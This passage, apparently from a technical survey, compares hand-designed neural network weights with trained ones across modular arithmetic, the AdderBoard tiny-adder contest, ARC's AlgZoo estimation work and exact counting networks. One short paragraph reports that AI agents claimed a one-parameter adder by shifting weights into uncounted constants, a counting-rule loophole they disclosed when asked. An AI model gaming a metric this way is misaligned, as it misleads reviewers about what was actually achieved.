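Much smaller networks can also do the task. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that two neurons are enough if they apply a sine instead of a ReLU. A designer can also do it with three ReLU neurons. If s = a + b, they compute

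h = max(0, s) − p·max(0, s − p + 1) + p·max(0, s − p)

For 3 + 6 with a modulus of 7, this gives 9 − 21 + 14 = 2. The score from the lookup-table construction, 2ch − c², is then highest for the answer c that equals h.

Training is unlikely to find this network because its weights are huge compared with its margin. With a modulus of 113, the margin is only 1, while some output weights exceed 25,000. Weight decay penalises such weights heavily. The Fourier constructions use more neurons, but they achieve a large margin with small weights, which training favours.

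### Multiplication and other operations

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. The ways of rearranging a deck of cards form another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the Fourier account to networks trained on other groups, using matrices instead of angles. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studied a generalised form of modular addition and again found one frequency per neuron, with the frequencies spread evenly across the neurons.

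The account is less settled for rearrangements. McCracken and colleagues describe later work that found that networks trained under the same conditions sorted rearrangements into subsets called cosets instead of using the matrix method. They propose a common description of both cases but haven't tested it on the many groups in between.

Gromov couldn't find weights for modular multiplication, although networks learned it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that trained transformers turn the multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network adds the exponents with the Fourier method. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in the numbers themselves instead of the exponents, and the pattern seemed to need every frequency.

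*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks trained on groups learn concepts that mathematicians use. It found some evidence that the networks represent a + b and b + a as related and that they distinguish certain subgroups, but no sign that they treat the identity element (zero, in addition) as special. None of the networks could reliably add zero to a number that was missing from training. A network using the Fourier method would be expected to fail in this way, because it represents zero as just another angle and has no learned angle for a number it never saw in training.

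### A binary adder without carrying

Primozic, in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, trained a network to add two eight-digit binary numbers, dropping any overflow. The usual electronic circuit adds the digits from right to left and passes a carry from each position to the next. Primozic expected the network to learn similar logic gates and thought it might need at least eight layers. A network with three layers, 30 neurons and 422 parameters learned the task perfectly, at least from some random starts.

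The first layer of the trained binary addition network works like a digital-to-analogue converter, the component that turns stored digits into a sound signal. The weights double from each digit to the next, so a neuron's input is proportional to the sum of the two numbers. The neuron's output rises and falls in a wave as this sum increases, and the later layers combine these waves and convert them into the binary digits of the answer.

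A three-digit example shows why the network doesn't need to carry. To add 011 and 110, it weights the digits by 4, 2 and 1 and gets 3 + 6 = 9. As one counts up from zero, the last binary digit changes at every step, the middle digit at every second step and the first digit at every fourth. At 9, the last digit is 1 and the other two are 0, so the answer is 001. This is correct because three-digit binary numbers wrap around at 8, and 9 is 1 more than 8.

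Primozic chose an activation function shaped like one period of a flattened sine wave, which probably made this solution easier to find. Repeatedly rounding the weights towards simple values during training made the pattern visible.

A designer can simplify the trick that the trained network learned. If s is the sum, a digit is 1 exactly when −sin(2π(s + ½)/T) is positive, where T is 2 for the last digit, 4 for the next and so on up to 256. Eight sine neurons, one for each digit, are therefore enough. Each needs 16 weights and a bias, for a total of 136 parameters, which is less than a third of the number in the trained network. The hand-built network gets every sign right, but some of its outputs are close to zero, while Primozic's later layers produce clean values of 1 and −1.

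### Why the gap is small here

Modular addition has a symmetry that lets a designer calculate good weights. Adding 1 to either input always moves the answer forward by 1, and shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency. The designer can therefore handle each frequency separately and only has to choose the phases of a few neurons. Morwani and colleagues proved that, in a wide enough squaring network, only weights in this family can give the largest margin.

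Eight-digit binary addition has the same symmetry, with a modulus of 256. Primozic's network was surprising because people usually add binary numbers digit by digit, which hides the symmetry. A table of random facts has no symmetry, so anyone designing a network to store one has to satisfy thousands of unrelated requirements at once, with no short list of solutions to choose from.

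## When does the hand-built network do better?

A hand-built network does better on tasks with a short, exact rule, particularly when the aim is to make the network as small as possible or to handle inputs far longer than any in training. People have hand-built networks that are smaller or more accurate than the trained ones for adding ten-digit numbers, finding the second-largest number in a list, and checking whether a string has as many b's as a's.

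### A contest for the smallest adder

In early 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train as small a transformer as they could to add two ten-digit numbers. One agent's network had 6,080 parameters, and the other's had 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the task to everyone as a contest called AdderBoard.

An entry in the contest must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must contain an attention layer and write its answer one token at a time, and the code around the network may not do any adding. The contest ranks trained and hand-coded networks separately. Trained entries can use any learning algorithm that would also work on other problems.

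### Adding without carrying

Like Primozic's binary adder, the 36-parameter network that led the hand-coded ranking in February 2026, by a contestant called alexlitz, has no separate step for carrying. As *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains, it keeps the whole sum as a single number and writes the answer from left to right, much as a cashier counts out change starting with the largest notes. For 58 + 67, the steps are:

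| Digit to write | Amount left | Amount ÷ place value | Closest d + ½ | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 125 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tens | 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Units | 5 | 5 | 4.5 or 5.5 | 5 |

The right digit is the largest one that fits into the amount left. To find it, the network picks the digit d for which d + ½ is closest to the amount divided by the place value. When the division leaves no remainder, as always happens at the last digit, two digits tie, and the design has to break the tie in favor of the larger one. The carry from 8 + 7 is already part of the 125.

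The network gets the place values from attention, which computes a weighted average of earlier tokens. Each digit attends to the marker in front of its number (the start of the text, the plus sign or the equals sign). A standard method called ALiBi makes the attention weight fall with distance, here tenfold per position, so the weight gives the digit's place value. The first layer multiplies each digit by its place value, and the second layer averages the results. Digits the network has already written count as negative, so this average is proportional to the amount left.

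The network uses 64-bit numbers because the sum can have 11 digits, and a standard 32-bit number holds only about seven.

A network can also work out each carry from the digits it has already written, if it writes the last digit first. Suppose the digits a and b and an incoming carry produce the output digit z. Then

a + b − z = 10 × (outgoing carry) − (incoming carry)

A column's two digits minus its output digit equal 9 or 10 if the column carries, and 0 or −1 if it doesn't, so a single threshold can detect the carry. In 58 + 67, the units give 8 + 7 − 5 = 10 and the tens give 5 + 6 − 2 = 9, so both columns carry. The smallest adder so far, which Ganesan presented in *Infinity Machine* (2026), has five parameters and also gets its carries from its earlier output.

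### How the records fell

| 2026 | Smallest known hand-set adder | Smallest known trained adder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 311 | 8.6 |
| April | 10 | 57 | 5.7 |
| October | 5 | 57 | 11.4 |

The contest's April ranking gives 62 as the trained record and doesn't include the 57-parameter network, which its author had described in March.

An AI agent designed the five-parameter adder in eight minutes for $1.05, working only from the contest's rules. The adder got all 10,010 test sums right, including ten chosen to be difficult. A second agent independently designed one with six parameters. Ganesan gives the previous record as ten parameters, or six by a disputed count.

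### How much help training needed

In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) reduced someone else's trained network from 242 parameters to 57 in twelve steps. At each step, Zarechnev looked for trained weights that seemed unnecessary, such as a dimension close to zero or two nearly equal values. Zarechnev then removed or merged those weights and trained the smaller network again from random values.

Giving each of ten digits two coordinates would normally take 20 parameters. The trained coordinates lay close to a circle, so Zarechnev replaced them with evenly spaced points on an arc, which takes only three. In the last step, one matrix of ten weights was used for three different purposes. Restrictions that ruined a larger network often worked in a smaller one, so nobody could plan the steps in advance. Training set the 57 parameters, but a person had designed much of the structure around them.

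The training data also needed careful design, because long carries are rare. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A carry that starts in the units and passes through all nine other columns therefore occurs in fewer than one in a billion random sums.

Zarechnev's curriculum began with 80% carry-heavy sums and reduced their share to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000 of 60,000. It also started with short numbers and gradually moved to longer ones. An earlier version removed the carry-heavy sums whenever accuracy rose. Accuracy then dropped, the sums came back, and the cycle repeated.

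About one in ten random starts succeeded with the old curriculum and 75 parameters, compared with three out of three with the new curriculum and 74 parameters. Zarechnev describes this as an increase to 100%, but three runs are too few to establish that. If the true success rate were 50%, three out of three would still happen one time in eight. The success rate of the 57-parameter network is unknown, because evindor's *MicroAdder* repository, where Zarechnev published the code, lists only one successful start for it.

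### What counts as a parameter

The size of a hand-set network depends heavily on the counting rule. The 36-parameter adder has 95 non-zero weights. The lower count excludes weights that only copy a value unchanged, and includes a value once even if the network uses it in several places. Its designer estimates that small changes and a looser rule could reduce the count to about 12. *TinyAdder*, the code for this design, also has a nine-parameter version, which the designer admits is pushing the rules. That count includes each distinct number only once and excludes the built-in function that generates the digits 0 to 9.

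AdderBoard counts a weight once even if the network uses it in several places, and it doesn't count fixed position encodings. Both rules help designers more than they help training. A designer can choose zeros, ones and repeated values wherever the calculation allows, while training gives almost every free weight a different value. Two trained weights count as one only if someone constrains them to be equal before training.

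Designers can also put knowledge of the task into constants that aren't counted as parameters. In the 36-parameter adder, the rate at which attention falls with distance is set to log 10, which builds in the fact that the numbers are in base ten. The adder's designer concedes that this constant should arguably count as a parameter.

Trained entries also benefit from leaving constants out of the parameter count, but less. Zarechnev's network has ten such constants, eight of which are zero, and would have 67 parameters if they counted. The investment firm Paradigm runs a stricter rival contest. According to its *About the Addition Competition*, frozen parameters and most other stored numbers count, although a shared weight still counts only once.

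In the session after the five-parameter design, Ganesan's agents claimed an adder with one parameter under a loose counting rule. They got there in two and a half minutes by moving four weights into the program as constants. Under a strict count, the adder still had five parameters. The agents described the loophole themselves when asked about risks for a reviewer.

### Why training misses the smallest adders

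A contest for the smallest network can't show that training is better in principle, because a designer could copy any good weights that training finds and get a network of the same size. In the terms used earlier for |x|, the approximation number is therefore never larger than the learning number. The hand-set record is an upper bound on the approximation number, and the trained record is an upper bound on the learning number.

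Papailiopoulos says the hand-coded networks lead for the same basic reason, that gradient descent doesn't have to be able to find them. The memory network that got 672 facts right only with copied weights is another case where good weights existed but training didn't find them.

The designer of the 36-parameter adder doubts that training could find it. The network produces enormous output scores, which would probably make training unstable, and hardly anyone trains in 64-bit precision.

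Weights of very different sizes are another obstacle to training. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* describes a design with about ten parameters that replaces attention with a fixed window over three neighbouring columns. The design weights the columns by 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which is enough for all but longer chains of carries. However, the post reports that such weights are hard to learn. One likely reason is that the smallest weight rarely matters. The column two places to the right can affect a digit only when the column between them adds up to 9, which happens one time in ten.

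### Finding the second-largest number

The contest compares networks of different sizes, so it doesn't show whether a designer can do better at the same size. *AlgZoo* provides a cleaner test. It is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, released in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

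These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update the same hidden neurons after each. The smallest has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC also wrote weights for this network by hand. If p and q are the two neurons and x is the number it is reading, the updates are

new p = max(0, x − p + q)

new q = max(0, −x + p − q)

At the end, the score for the first position is p − q and the score for the second is q − p. The whole calculation takes three steps:

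1. Both neurons start at zero. After x₀, p is max(0, x₀) and q is max(0, −x₀). One of them is zero, and p − q equals x₀ whether x₀ is positive or negative.
2. After x₁, p is max(0, x₁ − x₀) and q is max(0, x₀ − x₁), so p − q equals x₁ − x₀.
3. The scores are therefore x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second.

If x₀ is smaller, the first score is positive and the second is negative, so the network picks the first position. If x₁ is smaller, the signs reverse. With inputs 3 and −2, for example, the scores are −5 and 5, and the network picks the second position. The network is right for every pair of different numbers.

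The trained network has the same ten weights as the hand-built one, with the same signs, but their values don't cancel exactly. Where the two numbers are close, the difference between its scores is proportional to x₀ − x₁ only to within about one part in 2,048. On a graph of x₀ against x₁, this tilts the line between its two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The tilt creates two thin wedges of wrong answers, one on each side of the centre, with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians and the random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the network is wrong on about one pair in 13,000.

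Training probably stopped short of the exact answer because correcting the tilt would hardly reduce the loss. In the wedges, the two numbers are nearly equal, so the two scores are close together.

### Longer lists

| Numbers in the list | Parameters in the trained network | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% |

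For three numbers, the hand-built network makes about 150 times fewer errors than the trained one. ARC designed the hand-built network by analysing the trained one and improving on what they found.

For ten numbers, the trained network has 16 neurons and the hand-built one has 22. A network with d neurons has d weights from the input, d² between neurons and 10d to the output, so the hand-built one has 22 + 484 + 220 = 726 parameters, 68% more than the trained one's 432. Extra neurons would probably help a trained network too. ARC gives no accuracy for a trained network with 22 neurons or a hand-built one with 16, so these figures don't show which method is better at equal size.

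The larger design also started from the trained network. Two of its neurons, m and r here, approximately follow these rules:

new m = m + r

new r = max(0, x − m − r)

If the list begins 3, 9, 5, they take these values:

| After reading | m | r | m + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The sum m + r is the largest number so far, and m is the largest excluding the latest number. Other neurons in the trained network approximately compute the largest number excluding the second-latest or third-latest. ARC extended this pattern to all ten positions, which took 22 neurons.

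The hand-built design doesn't fully explain the trained network, which has only 16 neurons. Five fit the pattern, but most of the other eleven have denser connections. ARC also hasn't matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built design.

### What would count as understanding the network?

ARC requires a *mechanistic estimate*, rather than a good hand-built network, as proof that someone understands the trained one. A mechanistic estimate is a calculation that predicts the trained network's accuracy from its weights, without testing it on examples. ARC compares this with random sampling, the ordinary method of running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate must have an average squared error as small as sampling's for the same amount of computation.

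Sampling is hard to beat. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random lists gives an estimate of its accuracy with a typical error of √(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate with the same computing budget would have to come as close. Since one estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights to make many networks and averaging the squared error over them.

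For the ten-parameter network, the wedge calculation easily beats sampling. It takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to measure an error rate of one in 13,000. For 32 parameters, ARC roughly matched sampling by using approximate symmetries in the weights. For 432 parameters, ARC has no estimate that comes close to matching sampling, and says finding one would be a major research breakthrough.

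ARC also has a stricter test, *surprise accounting*, which adds up the bits of coincidence an explanation takes for granted. The explanation of the ten-parameter network uses the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four of them (14 bits), four comparisons between coefficients (4 bits), and two near-equalities to one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing its weights, and thinks 40 plausibly meets this condition.

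Readers have since made some progress in understanding the 432-parameter network. One reader found that four of its neurons closely follow a linear formula in the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. Keane grouped the neurons by behaviour and found that one group acts as comparators. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, the pattern of comparators that switch off shows how far apart the two numbers are.

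Keane also set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. Its mistakes therefore come from interference by the other eight inputs. Neither reader had yet turned their account into the kind of accuracy estimate ARC wants.

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that beats sampling for wide networks with random weights. It also conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation procedure if it can use the history of how training chose the weights. If the conjecture is true, one could accurately estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play any games. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, but it is unclear whether these estimates will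 extend to trained ones.

### Counting far beyond the training data

A trained network's errors can grow when its inputs are longer than the training examples. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. The network reads one letter at a time and predicts the next. Once the b's start, it has to count to predict exactly when the string will end.

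They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose gates control how much of its memory it keeps and how much it adds. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1. The hand-built version stores the count in one memory value:

new count = (forget gate) × (old count) + (input gate) × (change)

The hand-built LSTM adds 1 to its count for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. The count is exact if the input and forget gates both equal 1. A forget gate of 0.99 would lose half the count in about 70 steps. An LSTM gate only approaches 1 as its input grows, so the designers used a weight of 127, which brings the gate to within 10⁻⁵⁵ of 1.

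The hand-built network is right for strings of any length. Lan and colleagues trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and random starts. The best one was trained on strings with up to 21 a's and handled strings with up to 72. It had learned to count, but its counter gradually lost value, and at 73 a's it began to accept strings that were one b short. On strings with up to 1,500 a's, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right.

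### Why the exact network has a worse training loss

One might blame gradient descent for failing to find the exact weights. Lan and colleagues argue that the loss itself is at fault, because the exact network is not at its minimum. They compared the lowest training losses they could find close to each network:

| Loss | Near the exact network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
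| With a penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| With a penalty on squared weights (L2) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length, in bits | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when the network gives the correct next symbol a higher probability. Another trained network had an error of 0.357, slightly lower than the exact network's, but an accuracy of only 65%. A network can get a lower error than the exact one by fitting chance patterns in the training sample. For example, the letter after an a is b with probability 0.3 in these strings, but it might be b 33% of the time in the sample. On those letters, a network that predicts 0.33 would have an average error of 0.634, compared with 0.636 for one that predicts the true 0.3.

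Penalties on weights, which are meant to prevent such overfitting, make the problem worse here. The exact network needs large weights to keep its gates at 1, and a single weight of 127 adds 127², or 16,129, to the sum of squares. A leaky counter with small weights incurs a much smaller penalty.

The last row uses an objective called *minimum description length* (MDL), which adds the bits needed to write down the network to the bits needed to encode the data with its help. A short whole number like 127 takes fewer bits to write down than a smaller weight such as 0.02234, which has more digits. Designers did well on AdderBoard for the same reason, since a round or repeated number often adds nothing to a network's measured size there.

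Lan and colleagues could check only the area around a few networks, so a different exact network with a low ordinary loss may exist. Automated search can also find exact solutions. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Lan, Geyer and colleagues used MDL to train small networks on this language, several harder ones and addition, and proved that many of the resulting networks were exact for every input. Gradient descent can't minimise MDL, because MDL changes in jumps when a weight changes, so they had to use an evolutionary search, which makes random changes and keeps the networks that score best.

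### Starting from the exact solution

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started gradient descent from exact or nearly exact weights on three counting tasks. On all three, the network got worse at predicting new strings.

Without a penalty on weights, the damage was small. On strings of equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, the test loss rose from the theoretical optimum to 0.1% above it. With a penalty, it rose to 0.9% or 2.1% above, depending on the penalty. On matched brackets, the loss rose from 0.8% above the optimum to 1.0% without a penalty, and to 4.4% or 5.0% with one. The penalties were ten times as strong as those in the table above, which may have exaggerated their effect. The weights also lost their simple values. In the network for a's, b's and c's, the number of bits needed to write down the weights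 rose from about 600 to about 20,000.

When Abudy and colleagues used an evolutionary search with MDL instead, the search usually kept the exact network or found a simpler one. For a task with nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), their hand-built network took 967 bits to describe. The search reduced it to 431 bits and kept the test loss within 0.4% of the optimum.

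## What causes the gap, and what does it say about theory?

A hand-built network's distance from the best possible network has two parts:

loss(hand-built) − lowest possible loss = [loss(hand-built) − loss(trained)] + [loss(trained) − lowest possible loss]

The first bracket is the gap. The second, the *training shortfall*, is the possible improvement that gradient descent fails to find. The training shortfall can't be negative, but the gap is negative whenever the hand-built network does better, as it did on |x|.

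Researchers usually measure only the gap, because they can do so by running two networks and comparing them. To measure the training shortfall, they need a proof that covers every possible setting of the weights. Such proofs are rare and often too loose to help. For example, Adler and Shavit's lower bound on network size applies to an architecture that must be able to compute its ANDs in any order, so a network that computes one fixed list of ANDs could be smaller.

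A best network may not even exist. Suppose the target jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Two ReLU neurons can approximate it with

(max(0, x) − max(0, x − ε)) / ε

which climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance ε. A smaller ε always gives a smaller average error, but ε can't be zero, so no choice of weights is the best. *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (2026) shows that the same problem can arise with continuous targets.

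Theorists therefore judge training against two baselines. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) defines optimisation error relative to the lowest loss that any weights can approach, but its complete analyses compare the trained network with an explicitly constructed one.

A lower bound on the training shortfall is much easier to establish, because any set of weights that outperforms the trained ones provides one. For example, the copied weights stored 672 facts, whereas training had stored at most 504.

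### Very large networks and missing constants

One possible cause of the gap is that theorems often describe very large networks and ignore constant factors. The sparse construction for pairwise ANDs needs a width proportional to log⁸m for m features. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features, using base 2. With natural logarithms it is about 1.3 billion, and the theorem holds for either base. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, so the construction could still save neurons, but the theorem gives little guidance for a network with 1,000 neurons.

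*An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) notes that error estimates for ReLU networks on the same class of functions differ drastically depending on whether the proof constructs a network or only shows that one exists. A designer who follows a constructive proof may therefore get an error rate that reflects the method of proof more than the architecture.

One can test for this cause by building the construction at several widths and searching for the best constants at each, instead of taking them from the proof. If the gap disappears, the constants caused it. By the estimates given earlier, a better connection probability would make the sparse AND construction workable at 1,000 neurons, where it is otherwise useless. In the memorisation challenge, however, the hand-built recipe stored about a tenth as many facts as the trained networks, even after a search for the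 best settings at every size.

### Worst cases and averages

Many theorems guarantee a small error on every allowed input, while training minimises the average error. A hand-built network that spreads its errors evenly can therefore have a higher mean squared error than a trained one, even though its worst error is smaller.

The need to prove an error bound also affects the design of hand-built networks. Newgas notes that the sparse AND construction minimises the interference in each neuron because its proof depends on this. Training only has to reduce the error left after the read-out combines many neurons, so a trained network can have noisier neurons if more of them contribute to each answer.

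One test is to score both networks by both standards. Another is to train a network on a loss that weights large errors more heavily and see whether it becomes more like the construction. A network did so in compressed computation, where raising the loss exponent from 2 to 4 replaced dedicated neurons with shared codewords. Newgas trained only with root-mean-square error, so it is unclear whether a higher exponent would make the dense AND circuit sparser.

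### A few weight values instead of many

Designers often restrict weights to two or three values, which makes a network easier to analyse but limits how much it can store. A weight with three possible values holds at most log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so a network made entirely of such weights can't match the 2 bits per weight that training reached on a random table of zeros and ones.

The recipe in the memorisation challenge has a further handicap, because its decoder does not depend on the facts. All the information about the facts has to fit into the three-valued encoder, which may be why training the decoder increased capacity so much.

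A researcher can test this cause by rounding a trained network's weights to a few values or by letting a hand-built network's weights vary. In compressed computation, restricting the encoder's weights to two values and calculating the decoder from them raised the loss by only 13%, whereas *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* reports that a random network had 56 times the trained network's loss. On that task, putting the large weights in suitable places matters far more than tuning each one.

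Having few values isn't always a handicap. On the Universal-AND task, training itself settled on two values for each neuron.

### Parts that adapt to each other

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, while a designer often sets one and then the other. If this contributes to the gap, training both parts should improve performance by more than the sum of the gains from training each alone.

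We can test whether the two improvements are independent by training each part alongside a hand-built version of the other, then training both together. If they are independent, the joint improvement factor should equal the product of the two separate factors. It should be larger than that product if training one part makes training the other more useful.

Two experiments show no sign of this. In Dugan and colleagues' fact-storing network, the joint improvement was smaller than the product of the separate improvements. In compressed computation, multiplying the separate improvements gives a predicted loss about 1.5% below the fully trained network's, so the joint improvement was again slightly smaller than the product.

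Compressed computation showed that adaptation is a bigger problem for someone who copies a finished network piece by piece. Retraining the encoder while holding the new decoder fixed shows whether the decoder itself is at fault.

### Accidents of the data

Training can also exploit something in the data that the designer didn't know about. Removing the suspected cause and retraining the network can test for this. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the unintended mixing from compressed computation, the trained network lost its advantage. Shi and colleagues caution that the curves come from single runs without error bars, although several other checks supported the same conclusion.

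Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a similar test on the network trained on fourth-power errors. They trained one version with the random embedding that had caused the original mixing, and another in which the output step cancelled the overlaps exactly. The losses differed by less than 1%, so this network's performance didn't depend on the overlaps.

The distinction is less clear for random facts, because the task is to memorize the accidents of a particular list. If two names happen to share a word, a good method should use that, and someone designing a network by hand can look at the same list. A fair test would redraw the facts several times and compare both methods on each list. The challenge used the same random seed throughout, but with thousands of facts, a lucky draw is unlikely to explain a factor of ten.

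These five causes don't obviously account for the gap that Garcia and colleagues found. Their best construction has the right growth rate and fits all its weights to the particular facts, yet it needs about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained network.

### A formula for squaring a number

But in approximation theory, the study of how well simple functions can imitate complicated ones, hand-built networks can be far more accurate than trained ones. In a standard example, *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) constructs a deep network that approximates x² for x between 0 and 1.

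The network's building block is a "tooth", a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

Feeding the output of one tooth into another doubles the number of teeth. After s layers, the result is a sawtooth g_s with 2^(s−1) teeth. The network starts with x and subtracts smaller and smaller sawtooths:

f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4ᵐ

For x = 0.3, the correct answer is 0.09, and the network approaches it as follows:

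| Layers m | g_m(0.3) | f_m(0.3) | Error | Largest error for any x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.09375 | 0.00375 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.090625 | 0.000625 | 0.00098 |

The function f_m consists of 2ᵐ straight pieces that touch the curve x² at their ends. A straight line between two points of this curve, a distance h apart, is off by at most h²/4. With h = 2⁻ᵐ, the largest error is

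2^(−2m−2)

Each extra layer halves the length of the pieces, which divides the largest error by four. Ten layers, with only a few neurons each, give 1,024 pieces and a largest error of about 0.00000024. A network with one hidden layer would need about 1,000 neurons to produce as many pieces, because each neuron adds at most one bend.

A network that can square numbers can also multiply them, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). Yarotsky used multiplication to build polynomials, which can approximate any smooth function.

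### How close does training get?

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, tested whether ordinary training reaches the accuracy that such theorems promise. One of their targets was a very smooth function of eight variables:

exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64)

Theory suggests that a network can approximate this function very accurately, but none of the trained networks got more than about three digits right. Compressed sensing, which fits a sparse combination of polynomials using a relative of the Lasso, reached nearly eight digits with the same kind of samples. The samples therefore contained enough information for a much more accurate approximation. Rounding wasn't the main obstacle, because training in double precision typically gave no more than four digits, even on extremely smooth functions.

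Adcock and Dexter proved that a suitable architecture and training procedure can match compressed sensing. The network in their proof imitates polynomials, so it shares their weaknesses. On a less smooth function of eight variables, the best ordinary trained networks had about a fifth of the polynomial method's error. On a function that jumps from 0 to 1, the polynomial method failed to converge in two or more dimensions, while the trained networks were accurate to up to two digits.

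Better weights also exist for the jump. A small network needs a weight of 1/ε to reach an error of about √ε, as in the two-neuron formula given earlier, so an error of 0.001 takes a weight of about a million. The trained networks started with weights near zero, and these never grew large enough. Large weights were also an obstacle to training an exact counter.

In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023) started training from a version of Yarotsky's construction. Their networks had five hidden layers of four neurons each. The sawtooth layers form 2⁵ = 32 straight pieces, and the peak of each tooth can move to suit the target. In one variant, they first trained only the peak positions, which also determined the height of each sawtooth. This kept all 32 pieces. They then trained every weight freely. The table gives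 mean squared errors on x³ over 30 runs.

| Start | Training | Best run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻² |
| Sawtooth | Ordinary | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sawtooth | Peaks first, then all weights | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

About half the random starts failed because of dead neurons, which explains their poor average. Even the best random start had about 270 times the squared error of the best sawtooth network, or about 16 times the typical error. Training therefore falls short by at least that much on this task.

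We can see what went wrong by comparing these results with straight lines drawn between evenly spaced points on the curve x³. Eight lines give a mean squared error of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, and 32 give about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. The best randomly started network was therefore about as accurate as eight lines, and the best sawtooth network was slightly more accurate than 32.

Networks with random initial weights start with few linear pieces. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that their average number of pieces along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, although the maximum can grow exponentially with depth. Its experiments suggest that training doesn't change this number much.

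Gradient descent has trouble adding pieces because a neuron creates a bend only where its input crosses zero. In a random network that Milkert and colleagues examined, no neuron in the first two layers had such a crossing, and no tiny change to the weights would have produced one. The slope of the loss therefore did not reflect any benefit from adding a bend.

A lack of data can also make a good approximation impossible to find. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021) proves that a small, accurate network can exist even when no method could find it from the number of samples available. But a lack of data can't explain the results for x³, because every method had the same 500 points on a simple curve.

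The sawtooth networks are hybrids, so their success doesn't show that training is unnecessary. When Milkert and colleagues used the method in the final layers of an image classifier, it was ahead early in training but finished with about the same accuracy as the ordinary version. They suggest that classifying images may not require such precise functions.

### Does matching a trained network show understanding?

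The memorisation challenge uses hand-set weights to test how well people understand trained networks. The case for this test is that a verbal explanation can leave out something important without anyone noticing, while a recipe for setting weights that has the same omission will store fewer facts. Its designers hope that once any recipe performs about as well as training, trained networks will become easier to decipher.

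Success on this test is weaker evidence than failure, because a different mechanism can produce the same score. In the experiment with eight famous names in *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models*, the trained network only partly relied on the predicted mechanism, and comparing accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed this.

The challenge's designers accept this point and ultimately want recipes whose weights and neuron activity also resemble those of trained networks. Shi and colleagues describe such evidence from a later study of AND tasks by Adler and others, who found recognisable routing patterns in the signs of trained weights. To show that a network uses a pattern, researchers have to change the activity of particular neurons and check that the output changes as predicted, because even a close resemblance doesn't establish this.

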